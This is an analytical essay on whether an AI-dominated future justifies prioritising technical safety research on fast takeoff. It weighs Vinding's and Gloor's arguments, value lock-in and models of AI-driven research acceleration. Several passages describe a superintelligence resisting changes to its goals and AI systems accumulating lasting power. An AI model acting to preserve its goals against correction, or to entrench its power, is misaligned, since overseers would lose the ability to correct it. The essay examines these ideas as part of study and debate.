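# Does a future dominated by AI justify prioritising technical safety research on fast takeoff?

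## The argument and its unstated premises

Effective altruism is a movement of people who compare causes to find where their limited money and time can do the most good. Many of its members give great weight to the long-run future because far more people may live then than live now, and this leads many of them to focus on artificial intelligence (AI). If machines come to match and then exceed human abilities, artificial minds of some kind may end up with most of the power to decide what happens, so anyone who cares about the long run has reason to care how that goes. 80,000 Hours (2020), a career-advice organisation that has made this case itself, wrote in its podcast notes that such arguments had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and many career changes.

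Human-level AI, in the definition that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put to AI researchers in a survey, is a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The definition is looser than it looks. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the list of human jobs keeps changing: a couple of centuries ago nearly everyone farmed, and as machines take over some jobs, people move into the ones machines cannot yet do. Still, it marks a rough starting line. Takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human-level ability and AI that far exceeds humans in almost all areas. In a fast takeoff, as Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2014) use the term, that period lasts months, weeks or days; in a slow one it lasts years or decades. (How long it will be until takeoff begins is a separate matter,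 which people in the field call timelines.)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Technical safety research is work on AI systems themselves that aims to align them or to show whether they are aligned. Work on laws, institutions or public values may also improve AI's effects on society, but it is not technical safety research.

### The quick step

Vinding, whose own concern is reducing suffering, returned to the subject four years later with a narrower complaint. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022), he reported an impression that altruists who work on AI risk sometimes take "a rather quick step" from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the practical view that technical safety research on the dangers of a fast takeoff is the most promising way to prevent bad outcomes. He argued that one could accept the premise and reasonably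 adopt quite different practical positions.

Vinding identifies several places where the step could fail. Both "AI" and "dominated" cover a wide range of possibilities. AI could come to dominate gradually, over decades or even centuries. Even if its development is fast, growth could be spread across an economy of machines rather than concentrated in one system. And someone who wants to influence an AI future might do more by saving money for later, or by improving institutions and values, than by working on AI directly. Vinding also anticipates the reply that fast or concentrated scenarios deserve priority because more is at stake in them, or because influence over a single powerful system has a larger effect. He doubts this because values could also become permanently fixed in a slow scenario, and anyone who hopes to influence the decisive system must first guess which one it will be. He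 leaves open whether fast or slow scenarios are the better focus.

He hedges all this heavily. At the start he says that he is not describing the most common view among people who work on AI risk, and that the practical position is not necessarily unreasonable. At the end he says that his points probably don't contradict anyone's explicitly endorsed views. He worries about a set of implicit models and the vocabulary that goes with them. He suspects "a sort of collective availability heuristic", in which people judge a scenario likely because it comes easily to mind, and it comes easily to mind because everyone around them keeps talking about it.

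Published arguments support the concession that nobody moves directly from an AI-dominated future to prioritising technical safety research on fast takeoff. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the essay Vinding's 2018 critique answers, Lukas Gloor (2016) states that his conclusion does not require everyone to do technical work on alignment. Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace come closer in *Longtermists should work on AI*, where they argue that AI-related work is the best option for most people who put the long-run future first. Yet the careers they list as AI-related include politics, community building, earning money to give away, psychology, and writing plausible fiction about advanced AI.

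The charge therefore has to be one of drift between claims, which is how Vinding put it in 2018. He said Gloor moved back and forth between the broad claim that we should focus on futures in which something other than biological human minds is the main force, and a much narrower one about rapid growth driven mostly by software. Vinding thought the broad claim hardly differed from saying that altruists should try to influence the long-term future. His point about emphasis is fair, but drift is hard to document. The 2022 essay offers an impression, without a survey or a quoted example, so it cannot establish how many people reason this way. It is easier to assess whether the reasoning would be any good, because we can write down the missing premises and examine them.

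### The premises written out

To get from the starting premise to the practical conclusion, something like the following has to hold:

1. AI will dominate the long-run future.
2. The change will be fast: takeoff will last days to months.
3. Fast change will concentrate power in one or a few AI systems.
4. Whether those systems are aligned will decide how the future turns out.
5. Technical work done now makes it more likely that they will be aligned.
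6. Technical work does this better than any other use of the same effort.

Therefore technical safety research aimed at fast takeoff is the best way to prevent bad AI outcomes.

The numbering is not Vinding's, and he spends most of his essay on speed, concentration and the alternatives to technical work. The premise that alignment decides the outcome deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Even Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which forecasts very rapid change, lists problems that alignment alone would not settle, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space.

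AI's importance does not establish the premise that technical work done now can influence how it turns out. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel accepted that AI will very likely be among the most transformative technologies ever developed, but denied that this alone gives anyone a reason to work on it. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to say what an individual early in their development could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living now would have had little idea where to start. For Garfinkel, an event offers influence over the long run only if it could turn out in different ways and the result would last.

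The last premise is a comparison. Vinding's first reply to Gloor in 2018 included a complaint about opportunity cost, meaning the good one gives up by not doing something else. The relevant measure is marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of effort, given what others already do. A town may need a fire brigade far more than a library, but if it has forty firefighters and no librarian, the next salary may do more good at the library. Technical safety research could likewise be the most important work in the world overall and still be a poor choice for the next person if the field were crowded enough. Campos and Ace reply that the returns to AI work are so high that it stays far ahead of the second-best cause even as those returns diminish. They may be right, but they don't estimate how quickly the returns fall.

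The argument needs its premises about the speed of takeoff and the concentration of power to justify aiming research at fast takeoff in particular. Without them, there may well still be a good case for alignment research. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting under *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), called such research a top priority whether takeoff is fast and power concentrated or takeoff is slow and power dispersed.

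### Advice to researchers and advice to altruists

The conclusion also combines two recommendations, that safety researchers should focus on fast takeoff and that altruists should do safety research. People easily conflate them, perhaps because so many of those who discuss the question already work in the field and no longer have to decide whether to enter it.

The recommendation to do safety research and the recommendation to focus that research on fast takeoff can each hold while the other fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of someone's work does 3 units of good in safety research for fast takeoff, 2 units in safety research for slow takeoff, and 5 units in improving institutions. Someone committed to safety research should then work on fast takeoff, but an altruist who is free to choose should work on institutions. If the figure for slow-takeoff research were 6 instead of 2,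 the altruist should do safety research, but on slow takeoff.

The best-known argument for focusing on fast takeoff is about how safety researchers should divide their time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise them to concentrate on fast takeoff because less safety work would get done in that case, so extra work would count for more. This compares one kind of safety research with another, not with institution-building, saving money or anything else outside the field. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also limit their advice. They say that someone doing technical work may reasonably plan as if takeoff will be fast, but that it would be a mistake to assume this when choosing a broad strategy, since the strategy may itself affect how likely a fast takeoff is. An altruist deciding what to do with a career or a fortune needs a further argument that compares safety research with other ways of using them.

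### What a low joint probability does and does not settle

Grant that AI will dominate the future. Five premises remain. Suppose each of them is 70% likely, given that the ones before it are true, which is a fairly generous figure for claims of this kind. The probability that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. An argument in which every single step looks more likely than not can, as a whole, be far more likely to fail than to succeed.

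In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) listed five claims on which his own safety research depended and gave each a probability, conditional on the earlier ones. He put 95% on the claim that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do) would be a very big deal if it appeared in a world like the present one, and 60% on the claim that it might come within about fifty years and before anything else as disruptive. He put 70% on the claim that thinking ahead about it can do good, 70% on the claim that developers would use good alignment solutions, and 50% on his own research being the right kind. The product is about 14%. He noted that this was somewhat below his actual enthusiasm for the work, which he continued.

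That was not obviously irrational, partly because multiplying probabilities gives a result that depends heavily on the number assigned to each premise. Five premises at 90% each multiply to 59%, but at 50% each they multiply to 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a cautionary example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver published a piece on the six stages of Donald Trump's "doom" and put his chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Trump won it. Reaching 2% over six stages takes an average of only about 52% per stage, which does not look like a reckless estimate.

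The multiplication is sound, but each later figure has to be estimated as if every earlier stage had happened. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky makes this point and argues that people tend to keep reasoning from the world they started with. Somebody who had watched Trump survive the early stages should have concluded that the original picture of him was wrong. Likewise, somebody who imagines that takeoff has been fast should ask what about AI must have made it fast, and whether the same facts would also tend to concentrate power. The figure for concentration might then rise well above 70%. In Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky also warns that a person who refuses on principle to assign high probabilities can drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero by splitting it into enough steps.

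The chance that an argument works is also different from the chance that its conclusion is true. The 17% applies to only one route to the conclusion. Shlegeris took another, and none of his five claims concerns how long takeoff lasts or how many systems end up with power. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how assigning a moderate probability to each of many alternative ways for something to be true can make the total far too high.

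Even if 17% were exactly right and no other route existed, that would not settle what to prioritise, because priorities depend on expected value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two quantities: how probable a scenario is, and how much good a given effort does if that scenario comes about, which it calls leverage. The expected value of work is its leverage in each scenario multiplied by the probability of that scenario, summed over all scenarios. Work aimed at an unlikely scenario can therefore be worth prioritising if its leverage there is high enough, just as it can be worth insuring a house that will probably not burn down.

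Suppose technical work aimed at fast takeoff does 100 units of good if all five premises hold and none otherwise, while an alternative does 10 units either way. The technical work has an expected value of about 17 units, which is more than the alternative's even though the argument for the technical work probably fails. If it did only 50 units of good when the premises held, its expected value would be about 8 units, which is less than the alternative's. The break-even point is about 60 units, six times the alternative's 10.

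Both of the fixed numbers in that example are too simple. Research aimed at fast takeoff would probably do some good in a slow one, which lowers the ratio it needs. The alternative is not certain to deliver its 10 units either, since it also rests on a chain of premises. After criticising the published case for AI work, Garfinkel said that he knew of no slam-dunk for improving the long-run future in any cause area, and partly for that reason he remained fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. But the leverage figure can't be derived from the arithmetic. If people could simply assume a large one, they could defend work on any scenario, however remote, so a claim that effort does six times as much good in a fast takeoff needs evidence about what other people would already be doing in that scenario and what the future would be worth if the effort succeeded.

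## What a future dominated by AI covers

The calculations above assumed the first premise, that artificial minds will hold most of the power in the long run. Most people who think about the long run would probably accept some form of it, partly because it is so broad. It leaves open what sort of minds they are, how complete their power is and how they use it. Technical safety research would matter enormously in some of the futures this premise covers and hardly at all in others.

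### Kinds of AI and degrees of power

In his 2022 essay, Vinding describes three broad kinds of AI that could end up in charge. The first is advanced software trained on data. The second is brain emulations, which are computer copies of individual human brains that respond as the originals would. The third is humans themselves, who stay in charge but keep altering their brains with gene technology and implants until their intelligence is mostly artificial by present standards. In that future, a visitor from today might well conclude that AI had taken over, even though nobody ever handed over power.

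Alignment involves a developer who intends something and a system that might do something else, as with trained software. A woman who replaces parts of her own brain over forty years is both the developer and the system, so it isn't obvious what aligning her would mean. Safety researchers could still test whether an implant changes what people want, so that she could find out before the operation.

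Power comes in degrees too. Vinding points out that an elected government is mostly in power in its own country, while even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power. AI could have either amount of power, or total power limited only by physics. How much power a ruler has doesn't determine how it uses that power. An AI with near-total control might consult everyone before each decision, and one with a narrow remit might act tyrannically within it.

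### Cases that test the definition

Suppose AI candidates win 60 of the 100 seats in an elected parliament. They can pass whatever they like until the next election if they vote together, but if they split 30 to 30 on every question, the 40 human members decide everything. And if human voters can remove the AI members, one could argue that the voters hold the power all along. A reasonable test of AI dominance is whether the AI members would still get their way if most humans wanted something else for a long time. Safety researchers could do useful work here, for example by checking whether an AI candidate would behave in office as it had promised. But whether AIs should have votes, and what to do about a voter that makes a million copies of itself the week before polling day, are constitutional problems that safety researchers could not settle.

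A world populated by emulated humans easily meets the definition, since every powerful mind in it runs on a computer, but these minds would have the memories, loyalties and grudges of people. An emulation would also start with the goals of the person scanned, so a developer would have less to instil. Vinding reports that many doubt emulation is possible, some because a single scan may miss how a living brain changes. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman identify two problems with relying on emulations to pursue a fixed purpose. Human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Human values also change over time. Technical researchers could check that a copy is faithful and watch for changes in its values, but deciding whom to scan and what rights the copies have might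 easily matter more.

If civilisation spreads far enough through space, some regions will lose all contact with one another. Vinding suggests that different AIs might then rule them in different ways, some roughly democratic and some autocratic. AI would dominate everywhere, but no single AI would control every region. Technical research could matter a great deal in this future, but only before the ships leave, because no later correction could reach a region that is out of contact. Finnveden and his co-authors think that colonising expeditions could keep their original values over such distances. Research that made this possible would preserve those values even if they were cruel.

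### AI as a lever on the long run

Gloor's case for prioritising AI does not depend on which of these futures occurs. He defines AI about as broadly as this report does, including "some outgrowth of information technology" even if it is spread over several interacting systems.

He argues that because nobody can predict the far future in detail, altruists should influence things that last and keep responding to events, such as institutions. The US Constitution still matters after more than two centuries, and the founders of the League of Nations helped to shape the United Nations even though the League failed to prevent the next war. People who build institutions only have to predict which ones will endure and respond well, not every problem that will come up.

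Gloor calls AI "the ultimate lever" of this sort. He has in mind a superintelligence, a system vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects. Such a system would choose its actions by its current goals. Those goals would usually be served worse if it came to want something else, so it would try to stop anyone from changing them. He therefore expects its goals to be more stable than the values of human leaders or the text of a constitution, and thinks there is a considerable chance that it would stay in control for millions or even billions of years. He also thinks more would be at stake, because a superintelligence would settle space faster and more efficiently than less advanced humans could, and would turn more matter and energy into computation, which might contain vast happiness or vast suffering. In futures without such AI, he expects the good that people do now to "dilute"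 as societies change or collapse.

A good deal depends on that dilution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform in an ordinary society loses a tenth of its remaining influence every century. About 35% is left after a thousand years and about half a percent after five thousand. Added up over all time, the reform amounts to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 10

centuries of full influence. Someone who shaped the goals of an AI that kept them for a million years would have ten thousand centuries of it. That is a thousand times as much, even if no single century matters more in the AI future than in the ordinary one. If the two were equally easy to influence, the AI future would deserve as much attention as the ordinary one even if it were a thousand times less likely.

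### Vinding's objections and the replies to them

Many of the objections in Vinding's 2018 critique concern how fast AI could improve, but several bear directly on the lever.

Vinding thinks Gloor's essay uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Gloor defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and infers that whoever has most of it is most likely to shape the future. But much of the discussion, Vinding says, is about cognitive ability, which is narrower. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People rely on a vast number of tools and other people to achieve their goals, and an AI that could outthink any human would still face a civilisation with specialised software of its own. He sees no grounds in Gloor's reasoning for putting the chance of an AI system overpowering that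 civilisation above, say, one in a thousand, which is also the break-even point under the invented numbers above.

This is a good objection to the idea of a single machine defeating everyone else, but a weaker one to the broad premise, because AI could acquire most of the power without defeating anyone. Governments and companies might delegate one decision after another to AI, for ordinary commercial reasons, until they could no longer manage without it.

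Vinding also doubts that an AI's goals would be so stable. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play good chess would try to gain resources and protect its goal of playing chess. Vinding replies that a robot that could do this would need an enormous range of abilities, many with aims of their own, such as keeping the whole system running. If the chess goal interfered with those lesser aims, they might displace it. Humans are a bit like this, with competing drives, none of which dominates permanently. Vinding also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects competition to make AIs' values drift even if those values are protected.

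Finnveden and his co-authors concede part of this. They say that humans seem to store their values as a scattered mixture of heuristics and intuitions, and that if AI systems do the same, nobody can be confident that new experiences won't sometimes shift their values. They answer that an institution made up of many AI systems could keep to its purpose even if individual systems occasionally strayed. This is a better defence than Gloor's because it doesn't require any single system to preserve its goals perfectly, though it does require somebody to build and defend the institution.

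Vinding and Gloor disagree about the stakes. Vinding argues that humans with advanced tools could settle space as thoroughly as a rogue AI could, and are much more likely to do so. The people who went would tend to be those keenest to expand, and he sees no reason why an AI should build much faster ships. Gloor replies in a footnote that AI would expand more quickly and efficiently than humans or their descendants with less developed technology. But Vinding's settlers have near-optimal technology, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

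Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. People who spent thousands of years crossing between stars with near-perfect software would probably have modified their own minds, and by Vinding's 2022 account they might then count as AI. His counterexample would then fit the premise, but classifying them this way would make Gloor's advice to focus on AI futures less informative.

Vinding treats Gloor's case as a chain of eight steps. He guesses that Gloor would give the whole chain a probability of about 0.77, while his own estimates multiply to about 0.00000004. He chose the individual numbers more or less at random within a rough range. Even at 75% per step, the chain comes to only about 10%, which he thinks is too little for Gloor's scenario to dominate all the others. That 10% is ample if influence on the other 90% of futures fades, as Gloor believes. But if those futures include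 human-led settlement of space with equal stakes and equally lasting effects, 10% is not enough, and Vinding may be right that actions which help across a broad range of moderately important outcomes do more good in expectation.

### How lock-in could happen

The whole lever argument therefore depends on whether anything people do now can last. Lock-in is a state in which values or power arrangements become fixed for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could bring about lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes, 2021), he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it.

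The Forethought paper defines lock-in in far more detail. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Human extinction qualifies, as does a moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. The second case allows for several powerful actors. Riedel's stricter 2021 definition, which appears in *What is lock in*, describes values as locked in when a single decision-making agency at the highest level, an arrangement Bostrom named a singleton, has values that do not change. This definition makes concentrated power part of the meaning of lock-in.

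Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and ask what a determined institution could do with it. The institution would first have to preserve its purpose. Written constitutions fail at this because they contain too little detail, and nobody can ask their drafters about a case they never imagined. An institution could instead store whole artificial minds that understood its purpose and start them afresh for each hard case. Digital storage makes the copying almost perfect. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in some period, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. The errors would not be independent if a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, could hit all the copies, so the institution would keep them far apart.

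The institution would then have to act on its purpose without drifting. AI systems have to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change their goals. The institution could limit the damage by often resetting systems to a state it had already tested, having less-exposed copies supervise them, and submitting important decisions to many copies that had received the evidence in different orders. It could also keep its systems away from any argument that reliably corrupted them. An institution worried enough about drift could halt philosophy altogether, or halt technological progress as well.

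Lastly, the institution would have to survive. Most past governments fell to foreign enemies, to successors with other ideas, to social change or to their own people. An institution with no military rival and no need for human soldiers or officials would have much less to fear from these. It could also watch everyone. According to the paper, renting computing hardware that probably matched or exceeded a human brain in raw operations per second cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and a hundredfold fall in price would bring this below $1,000. Stored energy or nuclear power would get the institution through the dark years after an asteroid strike. The three researchers thought alien civilisations were the only serious external threat, and probably not one for billions of years.

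They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where an institution could stagnate. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They are more confident that the institution could store its intended values or defend itself than that AI systems would stay true to those values. The scheme depends on solving at least an easier version of the alignment problem, in which the systems need only human-level ability and may be slow and expensive. Progress in technical safety research would therefore make deliberate lock-in more feasible for both dictators and democracies.

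### Whether lock-in needs a fast transition

This mechanism doesn't require a fast takeoff. Human-level AI would be enough, and an institution could become stable in stages, so there might be no particular year in which lock-in happened. The institution might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, working out along the way which values to keep.

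A slow transition may even make lock-in of some kind hard to avoid eventually. If a civilisation has a fixed chance p each year of entering a state it never leaves, the chance that it has done so after n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. The real chance would not stay fixed, and civilisation might collapse first, but even a low yearly risk can become a high total risk over periods as long as those Gloor has in mind.

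Speed could still matter in another way, because fast change could bring lock-in sooner and leave less time to think about what to lock in. If AI compressed decades of invention and political upheaval into a year or two, people in power might want drastic stability just to survive their own lifetimes. Once the surveillance and treaties were in place, they could extend them with little further effort. Vinding suggests that the chance of success and of avoiding accidental harm may be higher when growth is slow, which would favour working on slow scenarios, but he does not estimate how large the difference would be.

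Gloor concludes that altruists should choose what to support by its long-term consequences, and particularly by the difference it could make to futures ruled by superintelligent AI. Vinding fully agrees about long-term consequences, but rejects making AI-ruled futures a priority over everything else. Gloor also leaves open whether a narrow approach to AI or a broader strategy is better. He tentatively suggests, among other things, raising concern for suffering and for unfamiliar kinds of minds, but warns that such values may never reach an AI if researchers can't work out how to give it any. Someone who accepts the premise therefore has a reason to ask how any project would change a future in which AI holds most of the power. A test for hidden goals in a trained system might do well by that standard, and so might a law on what emulated people may vote for.

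## How fast and how soon

Lock-in can happen without a fast takeoff, but the case for prioritising technical research on fast takeoff depends on takeoff lasting days to months. People often defend that timescale with evidence about something else, such as how soon human-level AI will arrive or how much the latest model improved on the one before.

### Timelines, takeoff speed and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the trend, as when one new model brings as much progress as ten years at the old rate. It is distinct from both timelines and takeoff speed.

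Each of these can vary while the others stay fixed. If AI reaches human level in 2029 but doesn't far exceed humans until 2055, timelines are short and takeoff is slow. Reaching human level in January 2095 and far exceeding humans by April would be a fast takeoff on long timelines. Takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity if progress speeds up smoothly. A discontinuity can also be followed by a slow takeoff, for example if a lab finds a technique that raises AI to human level overnight and progress then returns to its old pace for thirty years. A surprisingly good new model is therefore a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but only weak evidence about how long takeoff will last.

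Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff by how long it lasts. They allow it to end either when AI far exceeds humans or when AI does almost all economically productive work. These two points could be years apart, because even after an AI surpasses every human engineer, it might be a long time before there are enough robots to do physical work such as bricklaying.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by today's standards. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

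The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months, but factories and regulators slow economic growth, so that output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This takeoff is fast by duration but slow by Christiano's measure. Duration matters more to safety researchers because it determines how long they have to respond to what they learn.

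Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and it would already transform the world and produce growth almost as fast as the better one. This argument is persuasive where many groups compete and small improvements are profitable. It is less persuasive if AI is nearly useless for research until someone finds a single missing idea, because then nobody would buy the slightly worse version.

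### A model of AI improving AI

Most arguments for fast takeoff rely on AI taking over AI research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because better machines would do more research but the easy discoveries would also run out, and either effect could be larger.

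Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, meaning the useful work AI gets from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how quickly A rises. R is research input, the work going into better software, and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and the larger it is, the more work each further improvement takes.

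Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, with k as a new constant:

(dA/dt) / A = k · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different number that passes 1 at the same point.)

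If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r is instead 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 35% more time than the last.

These small differences add up. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take a little over six years at r = 1.2 and about 53 years at r = 0.7. Even six years is much longer than the days to months of a fast takeoff, so an r above 1 does not guarantee one.

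The starting speed matters too. If automation supplied so many extra researchers that the first doubling took only a month, the thousandfold gain would take about six months at r = 1.2. Even at r = 0.7, where progress steadily slows, the first five doublings would take about ten months and make software 32 times as efficient. An explosion that slows down might therefore still be too fast for people to respond to effectively. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from AI that far exceeds humans.

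The A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, as more and more copies of an AI with roughly human research ability do the work. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming smarter.

Progress doesn't have to slow down just because each improvement takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and reuse what others had found, and how progress can accelerate when such gains outweigh the growing difficulty. In the equation, r can exceed 1 even when β is well above zero.

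### Chips, experiments and the length of each round

The model assumes that research input grows in step with software, but real research also needs things that better software doesn't supply, such as chips. Josh You of Epoch AI, an organisation that gathers data on AI, estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs. A million new AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

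*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible bottlenecks. Research might still need humans for some tasks, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. It might also run short of good data, or of computing power for experiments, for training new models or for running the AI researchers themselves. If AI speeds up only one part of the process, the part it can't speed up comes to limit the overall pace.

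Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one step's use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if that step needed no computing power, the total would still be 50, so progress looks rapid for a while, then stops at a factor of two unless AI learns to improve the other step as well. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they also expect spurts where a method is close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve only twofold, however many researchers work on it.

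Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer the bottleneck objection in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so automated researchers could run more and more experiments on the same chips. They also expect that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run several orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. If they are right, progress would start out much faster than it is now, and might then accelerate without new factories.

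Their reply works best if experiments on small models show what will happen on large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues have found that much past progress in algorithms helps mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this, in which new algorithms, however good, stop helping beyond a certain point until someone buys more chips. But they also suggest that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to keep buying chips, and that researchers with a fixed stock might look for other kinds. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Labs could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though that would be expensive.

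Each round of improvement also takes time, and smooth equations leave this out. An AI has to design a successor, and somebody has to train and test it, before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't rise to infinity by a fixed date, however large the gain in each round, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Ray Solomonoff's toy model from 1985 reaches infinity only because its rounds keep shrinking, from two years to one year to six months and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years.

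Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and his result still allows very fast growth. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806. If each round takes four months, the level rises about 900-fold in a year.

The length of a round limits how a takeoff of "days to months" could happen. If every round required six months of training, a three-month takeoff would be over before the first successor was ready, so AI would have to get from human level to far beyond it in a faster way. For example, it might improve the software that gives a model tools and memory, which should take much less time than training a new model. A takeoff of weeks would have to come almost entirely from these faster changes.

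The loop can also be financial, with better AI bringing in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside AI companies and could relieve some bottlenecks, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Political opposition can also impede these larger loops. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

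### Estimates of r

We can estimate the ratio r = λ/β from past growth rates, even though we can't observe λ or β directly. If software and research input both grow at steady rates, the gains from extra research must offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of software. This means r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

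For software, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. For research input, they use Epoch AI's estimates that each year staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

An r of 1 is the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, so even a small error in these figures could change the answer, and the errors may be large. In 2026 Ho estimated a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process, which includes much more than initial training. With research input tripling each year, that would make r about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain in initial training at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would make r about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

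Research input is also hard to measure. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and labs don't publish how much they spend on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input has been growing much faster than threefold and software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than it looks. The method also uses human researchers' past results to predict those of AI researchers, and it assumes steady growth, which an explosion would end.

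Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study of past progress that software would not accelerate on its own with a fixed research workforce, and Eth and Davidson estimate the same. Acceleration requires AI to add to the workforce. Eth and Davidson conclude that AI plausibly could do this, even on a fixed stock of chips. The estimates imply values from 0.4 to 2.1, a range too wide to support a much stronger conclusion.

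### What 2026 has added

Until recently, nearly all of this was theory, because AI did little AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how that changed. In 2021 its staff wrote their code themselves. From 2023 they used chatbots for short snippets, and by 2025 and 2026 coding agents were writing and editing entire files.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of that work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. However, Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

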